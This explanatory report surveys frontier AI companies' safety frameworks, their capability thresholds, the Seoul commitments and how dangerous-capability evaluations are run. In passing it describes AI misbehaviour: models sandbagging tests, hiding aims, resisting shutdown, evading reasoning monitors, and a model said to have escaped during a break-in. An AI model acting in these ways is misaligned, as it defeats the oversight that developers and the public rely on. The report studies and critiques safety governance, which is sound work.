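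Hubinger believed that fine-tuning and careful engineering could make capability tests reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to do the same for propensity tests. He therefore wanted the policies to leave an explicit blank where the safety test for the most powerful models should go. Researchers could fill it by learning to understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden aims. If a model became capable of seizing control before they did so, companies would have to stop scaling. Companies would then have a strong reason to move money and staff into that research.

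Much depended on whether governments made the rules compulsory. A reviewer of the post in early 2025 doubted that any company would stop on its own for as long as safety required. The reviewer thought the title was roughly right only for policies backed by international regulation, and that durable regulation was unlikely soon. The reviewer also noted that even Anthropic had not yet written its ASL-4 requirements.

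Paul Christiano had contributed much of the thinking behind METR's outline, but he made more modest claims for it. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that a lasting worldwide pause that also covered the production of computing hardware would reduce the risk more than any responsible scaling policy. He did not expect the world to agree to such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a pause in Western countries alone might do harm, because hardware would keep improving and development could move to places with looser rules.

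Christiano thought that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. A commenter found this wild, since a few years' delay might not be enough to solve a really hard safety problem. Christiano replied that he was assuming international regulation, and that a good policy would extend the pause much longer if the problem proved that hard. His estimate therefore applied to policies far stronger than the one Anthropic had published. He considered Anthropic's policy a significant step, mainly because it tied specific actions to specific test results, but he wanted independent oversight of changes to it and better outside checks on the company's security. He expected voluntary policies to help bring about regulation, and would otherwise have had serious reservations about them.

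Even Christiano had doubts about the name. He granted that a private company that imposed a 1% risk of extinction on everyone could hardly call itself responsible. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticized the name at more length in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thought the phrase implied that there was a safe way to scale and that a company should normally keep scaling. He also complained that supporters switched between talking about an ideal policy, which existed only in their heads, and the only real one. The complaint had some force, because Anthropic had promised to pause only until certain measures were in place, so it would never pause if it got them ready in time.

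In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who was working on technical standards for AI, objected to the whole method. In other dangerous industries, a company first decides what probability of disaster it will accept and then shows that its risk is lower. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs with an expected rate of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos found no such figure in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic described some dangers as unlikely without giving odds, and its ASL-3 security, by the policy's own description, would not keep out a state that was willing to pay. He proposed that a panel of experts estimate the yearly chance that particular countries would steal an ASL-3 model, and the consequences if they did. He also objected to what he called a "white knight clause", which he thought left the commitments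 without force, and wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

One objection is that nobody in 2023 had the data to calculate such odds. Campos pointed out that nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when serious accidents were too rare to show how often they would happen, and that they learned to make estimates through practice. But he also said that a reactor's risks are easier to limit than an AI model's, partly because engineers understand how a reactor works. His argument for stating an acceptable level of risk is stronger, since a company can do that before it can measure the risk precisely. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with the British guidance, also made verifiable risk thresholds one of its main recommendations.

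METR revised its outline on 26 October in response to criticism. Readers had worried that it seemed to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate worldwide pause if one could be achieved.

OpenAI's framework met a warmer but still wary reception in December. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) that it had exceeded his expectations, but he found parts of it vague and thought the Critical thresholds were too high, given that a mistake there could be fatal. He said the framework would work only if OpenAI kept to its spirit and did not game the measurements. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that although OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day, the tests in it were only illustrations and the scorecard meant to show each model's grades did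 not yet exist.

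## How other developers adopted frameworks

At the end of 2023, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, became the third developer to publish one on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, thirteen more companies promised to publish their own.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called Google DeepMind's capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company would run early-warning tests often enough to notice when a model was approaching one, and would then apply a plan to protect the model's weights and prevent misuse.

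The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had seven levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. At the first autonomy level, for example, a model could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a longer interval than Anthropic's fourfold or OpenAI's twofold. These details come from *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

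The least definite part of the framework was how the company would respond to a warning. In its plan, the company would weigh a model's benefits against its risks, which left it free to decide almost anything. Dragan and colleagues called the framework exploratory. They thought the models of the time did not yet pose these risks, and they aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

Later versions dealt more with what a model might do without a malicious user. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) set out the third version, which added procedures for models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct or shut them down. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, and added a level for manipulation. In April 2026 it introduced lower "tracked" levels to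 catch less extreme risks sooner.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu AI from China.

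Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies undertook to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
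- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one;
- in the extreme case, neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds;
- keep improving their methods, and give people inside the company responsibility and resources for the work;
- report publicly on how they were carrying all this out, and explain what part outsiders played.

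This went well beyond the White House commitments of 2023. But each company chose its own thresholds, and had to consult its government only "as appropriate". It could withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosing them would do it harm out of proportion to the public benefit. It could also change its approach if it explained why. Nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

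### From three frameworks to twelve

In August 2024, METR (2024) found that three of the sixteen signatories had detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naver and Magic, a small American company, had also published policies that summer, which METR included in later comparisons.

Most of the others waited for the deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind issued its second version on 4 February, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere published their first frameworks that month. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft and replaced it with a full version in August. NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments on 7 February, as MLex (2025) reported. The summit's date had given companies a reason to publish, but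 RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the summit itself exposed deep divisions over AI governance instead of continuing the work begun at Bletchley.

The table lists the twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 and the risks each covered then. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | First published | Framework | Risks covered |
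|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN, cyberattack, automated AI research |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Naver | June 2024 | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
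| Magic | July 2024 | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattack, automated AI research, autonomous replication, biological weapons |
| Meta | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons |
| G42 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats, cyberattack |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
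| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN, cyberattack, automated AI research |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use including CBRN and cyberattack, loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattack, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, discrimination at scale |

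All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so eight of the twenty signatories had not produced a framework of this kind. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices.

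The number of developers with frameworks seems to have stopped growing after early 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index covers only nine developers, too few to give a new total. Five of them had frameworks, and METR had already counted all five. Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba had none. In 2026, developers mostly revised existing frameworks, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all issued new versions in April.

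### What the frameworks share and where they differ

The twelve companies' frameworks overlap most on the least demanding commitments. METR found that every framework describes restrictions on how people can use a risky model, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. All but Naver's also cover the security of the model's weights. Nine define capability thresholds, but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's do not. Only seven describe trying to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and a company that doesn't try can easily miss that a model has reached a threshold.

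Companies did less to keep their Seoul promise to stop if necessary. Nine of the frameworks give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six give both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's gives neither. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

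The companies also differ over open weights. The Seoul commitments call for strong security for "unreleased" weights but do not address whether a company should release them, so companies that publish weights could sign without giving up the practice. In the government's announcement, Meta's Nick Clegg praised the company's new open model, Llama 3, and the head of the Technology Innovation Institute repeated its commitment to open-source models. For these companies, security against theft matters only until release, and deciding whether to release a model replaces most later safeguards. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that an open-weight model might never meet its standard for ASL-3. Meta reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and whose risk it could not reduce.

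The differences between frameworks on loss of control have narrowed somewhat. G42's and Amazon's frameworks do not list it as a separate risk, although Amazon's covers automated AI research. Meta left it out at first but added it in the new version announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under that version, Meta first checks whether a model has the minimum abilities needed to contribute substantially to a loss of control, then tests it on harder and more realistic tasks. Meta also considers how the model tends to behave. xAI's framework has listed loss of control from the beginning, but the Future of Life Institute found that the framework sets out threat models only for biological and chemical weapons.

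The frameworks also differ in who makes the final decision on a release, which matters because even a well-designed test has little effect if nobody knows who must act on the result. At OpenAI, company leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. It found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. The institute campaigns for stricter controls, but readers can check its judgements against the published policies.

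### How the idea travelled

The summits set a deadline, but companies also needed to know what to write in their frameworks. Much of the vocabulary the frameworks share came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of one executive from each of the six companies.

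According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, the group issued a brief on the components of a framework in November 2024 and one on thresholds on 7 February 2025. Longer reports on testing, safeguards and outside assessment followed later that year. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks within about three months of the first brief. The Seoul deadline fell in the same period, so the timing doesn't show how much the Forum contributed to these frameworks.

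In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies also agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but the Future of Life Institute noted that the Forum did not say which companies had shared what. The Forum's more recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, open for public comment until 21 December 2026, offers a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors would reach the same rating.

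METR, an outside organization, helped companies adopt frameworks. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it also advises the European Union's AI Office. For companies without a framework, METR (2025) wrote a fill-in-the-blank template and put it in the public domain. The template drew mainly on the European code of practice and secondarily on METR's comparison of company policies, so a new developer that used it would build partly on what the first companies had written. METR also drafted an example for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, held a conference on frameworks that included help for companies without one as a topic.

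Ideas also spread when people changed employers. In 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes the deal as a way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from its safety and evaluations laboratory. Meta rewrote its framework the following April. The hiring may have influenced the new version, but the sequence alone does not establish that.

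By then companies also had legal reasons to write or revise a framework, and the Future of Life Institute links the 2026 revisions to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. Anthropic now keeps two documents. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and that document covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains voluntary promises and uses "catastrophic risk" to mean much worse outcomes, such as a threat to human existence. Because the documents are separate, Anthropic can change its voluntary promises without rewriting its compliance framework.

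### Chinese developers

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, though the organisers had approached other Chinese companies. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry, led the effort.

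In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found the Chinese and Seoul commitments so alike, sometimes down to the wording, that he thought the Chinese text was probably modelled on the Seoul one. In the six-part English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), companies agree to set up safety teams, test models with red-teaming before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose models' abilities and limits, and research the risks of new applications such as agents and robots. They also promise "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, which the Seoul text does not mention and which matter a great deal to companies such as DeepSeek.

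Under the Chinese text, companies should define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they need not say when a risk would be intolerable, stop if they cannot reduce it, or publish a framework. The text therefore lacks the central if-then commitment. Singer suggested that the government, which wanted AI to boost the economy, may have seen red lines as too restrictive. He also thought that state backing could give the promises more weight than a purely private pledge, because the alliance's earlier work had led to Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

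Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three, but neither they nor Zhipu had published a framework when METR compiled its list. In July 2025 DeepSeek and other companies reported on how they had carried out the domestic commitments. A year later the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Its reviewers criticised Z.ai for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. Z.ai's chief executive had nevertheless signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

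## How capability thresholds are set

Developers that define capability thresholds mostly set them by the same reasoning. They start with a harm they want to prevent, then ask who might cause it, which step stops those people today, what model ability would get them past that step, and how much of that ability is too much.

### From a feared harm to a test

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for example, rests on stated assumptions. It assumes a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading universities, that might cause an event at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a team would still have to recruit one of the few specialists in the world, perhaps hundreds of people, who can take a new agent from design to use. A model reaches the threshold if it removes that obstacle by doing the specialist's part from beginning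 to end, but not if it only saves the team some reading.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Many professionals already have the knowledge this person lacks, so a model can be dangerous without matching a world expert.

The same reasoning can lead a company to set no threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with new laws, notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. Building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply. OpenAI therefore builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It has not dismissed the nuclear risk, but it says nobody can study it fully without access to classified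 information.

A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for its new weapons threshold is a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. If companies compared each model with the latest ones instead, many small improvements could add up to a great danger without any single model seeming to add much.

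According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on LessWrong, took this to mean that OpenAI saw persuasion as an everyday, reversible harm, and doubted that it would stay that way.

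Requiring a danger to be measurable can exclude serious dangers that are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) as research topics. The company is still developing threat models and tests for these and has set no thresholds for them. The 2025 revision also removed the explicit mention of "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet thought of. The LessWrong review objected that OpenAI would now add such dangers only once they became known, which defeats the purpose of preparing for them.

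The last step is to turn the description into a test. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on easier, substitute tests would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can rule this out, while a high score leads experts to study the model more closely and weigh all the evidence. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for early warning. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of three companies' policies, quotes Google DeepMind's promise that internal governance bodies will review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

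Companies usually publish a description of each threshold but not the score that counts as reaching it. Anthropic named sample tests in its 2023 policy but stopped doing so in October 2024. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. Instead, staff would have to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The change let staff use better tests but also gave them more room for judgement.

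### The thresholds now in force

The table compares four areas of risk. The OpenAI column follows the company's *Preparedness Framework*, which took effect in April 2025 and has two grades, High and Critical. The Google DeepMind column follows the third version of that company's framework, from September 2025, and omits the "tracked" levels added in April 2026.

| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
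|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophe, or replaces the rare experts needed for a new one | High: enables novices to create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the full production work without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
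| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with the past, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
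| Misalignment | Has enough access and ability that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | No threshold | Understands its situation and conceals its actions well enough that it might undermine human control |

The largest difference concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI has placed Astra at its highest grade for cyberattack ability, which Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't list. Anthropic's earlier policy had cyber operations under "active assessment" without a formal threshold, and version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI found no explanation, but suggested that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit the company's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which might not cover a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country.

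Anthropic and OpenAI also set their thresholds for misalignment differently. Anthropic's depends partly on how people use a model, since a model with moderate abilities could do great damage if staff relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems. The same model might stay below the threshold if it only answered customers' questions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, points out that only the cyber category in OpenAI's framework leads to safeguards against misalignment. A model that is good at deceiving its developers but poor at cyberattacks could therefore fail to trigger those safeguards.

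OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap with three tiers for loss of control. A model in the middle tier can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can act so stealthily that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers, except for the parts on self-improvement, exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

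### An example: doubling the pace of AI progress

A threshold for automated AI research has to describe a model's effect on a whole field. Anthropic split its threshold in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

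A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make that power three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. At double the pace, two years' growth happens in one, so effective compute grows about 81-fold a year. Growing 18-fold would not be enough, because each year's growth multiplies the last.

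Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. If it doubled the pace at which methods improve, they would become 9 times as effective in a year instead of 3. Computing power might still grow only threefold, because the extra research would not speed up the construction of chip factories or power stations. Effective compute would then grow 3 × 9 = 27-fold in a year, which is as much as it normally grows in a year and a half. To reach 81-fold with the same supply of computing power, methods would have to become 27 times as effective in a year, an improvement that normally takes three years. Even the assumption that methods would improve twice as fast is generous because, as Anthropic notes, twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

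The pace of progress must also be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The second comparison matters if research gets harder. Suppose effective compute had been growing ninefold a year and would now grow only threefold without AI, but AI researchers kept it growing ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace that was otherwise expected, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count. It wants the threshold to mark the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress, and it concedes that this has been difficult to define.

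Anthropic cannot directly observe how fast the field would be moving without AI, and it must separate the effect of automation from the effects of hiring more people and buying more chips. It counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress, so it does not have to wait for a full year of faster progress, but an expected doubling is easier to dispute than a measured one.

OpenAI's highest threshold for automated research, Critical, is harder to meet than Anthropic's. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, if OpenAI could sustain that pace for several months. But OpenAI's lower threshold, High, requires much less than Anthropic's. Anthropic has acknowledged that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

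Anthropic's definition of the automated research threshold also helps determine when the company must arrange outside reviews and when it promises to delay development. Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past this threshold. Other reports need an outside review only if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong case for safety, but this promise covers only models that are past the threshold or about to reach it.

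### Thresholds stated as risk

A capability threshold doesn't specify how much harm a company is willing to risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the two documents describe the main biological and cyber thresholds in almost the same words, so OpenAI cannot have derived both sets of thresholds from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent.

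A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a given amount of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise, by more than a certain number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

A company could derive a capability threshold from such a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accepted at most ten additional expected deaths a year from biological misuse, and that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The model could add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack each year. If 100 people a year attempted one, the model could raise each person's chance of success by at most one in a million. The company would look for the level of ability at which a model's help would raise the chance by that much, and set the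 threshold there.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds make the judgement about acceptable harm public, so people outside the company can dispute it. They also let a company compare different kinds of danger on one scale and account for safeguards, since a capable model with strong filters may add little risk.

However, nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. In the example, if 1,000 people would try instead of 100, the acceptable increase for each person is ten times smaller, and there is little evidence about which number is right. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions. They think governments have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

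Companies have adopted only part of this. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no maximum acceptable probability. Google DeepMind's levels refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale" without giving an amount. Companies have reason to leave such figures out, because risk is difficult to estimate and a published number of acceptable deaths would attract criticism that a competitor with vaguer wording could avoid.

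### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Eleven days later, it said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. It wanted the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect the abilities of future models. It also cited the possible Critical result and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

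Under the 2025 text, a model graded High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model graded Critical also needs them during development. These rules work only if the company recognises early enough how capable a model is. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

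OpenAI has since introduced a simpler trigger. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring during evaluations with tools and during reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Staff can apply this rule by comparing a new model with one they already know, without first deciding whether the new model fits the description of a particular danger.

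In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still developing a framework to codify its new practices at the time. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new *Preparedness Framework* by early December, so the April 2025 thresholds still apply. If the new framework follows the September and November documents, thresholds may matter less, because many safeguards would apply to every frontier model from the start.

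### Whether thresholds move as models approach

Critics of the frameworks argue that companies can reinterpret or rewrite a vague threshold when a model comes close to it. Their best evidence is Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later the company removed the threshold. It also dropped its promise to make a detailed case, once a model crossed AI R&D-4, that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

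Anthropic clarified the remaining threshold in April and again in July, each time choosing the reading that was harder to meet. In April it said the threshold referred to a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, and in July it excluded cases in which AI only prevents a slowdown.

The companies reply that their early thresholds were guesses. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative at the time. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that would lead to further testing. It said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought this level of ability called for the stricter safeguards. This explanation is believable for a threshold from the first version of the first such policy, but less persuasive for AI R&D-4, which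 Anthropic defined after eighteen months of experience and dropped eleven months later, when it could barely show that its models fell short of it.

Other revisions made thresholds easier to reach. OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical cyber ability required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in all software. The 2025 definition requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI applied it to its own model the following year. In biology, OpenAI made the High threshold harder to reach. Helping an expert develop a new threat was enough for High in 2023, but since 2025 such help counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. Anthropic added its misalignment threshold in 2026, and a model can meet it as soon as serious sabotage is plausible. It covers some of the same danger as AI R&D-4 at an earlier stage, although Anthropic's only firm promise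 at this threshold is to report on the risk.

According to GovAI, Anthropic said its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The 2026 rewrite weakened that incentive by requiring less of Anthropic when a model crosses a threshold, which may make its declarations more honest. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its smaller revisions but has not listed one for the 2026 rewrite.

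## How evaluations are run and interpreted

Whether a developer concludes that a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on which version it tests, how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, and how much time they have.

### One evaluation cycle

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to only a few partners in April 2026, went through a fairly typical cycle of tests for chemical and biological weapons risks. A model changes throughout its training, so developers save copies, known as snapshots, and test several of them. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

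Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. Tests involving people take longer, so Anthropic ran those on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic compared the automated scores of the two versions and concluded that the earlier one had similar dangerous abilities.

The testers then moved on to elicitation, giving the model search tools, software for working through long tasks, and time to reason before answering. When it failed, they studied the failure and rewrote the prompts. Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for someone to read the records of failed attempts, in case the model had only got stuck in a loop that a small change to the software would fix.

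Automated tests take few resources to run, and in 2023 Anthropic suggested using them as a filter, so that a poor score on a multiple-choice test could make a longer study unnecessary. Mythos Preview's scores were too high to justify skipping a longer study. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.574, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about obtaining and producing a dangerous virus, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the level worth noting, it scored 0.81 and 0.94.

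Anthropic therefore relied more on people. Over a dozen specialists tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help, and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The company had decided that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign that a model could help someone make a known weapon. For new weapons, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the specialists. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

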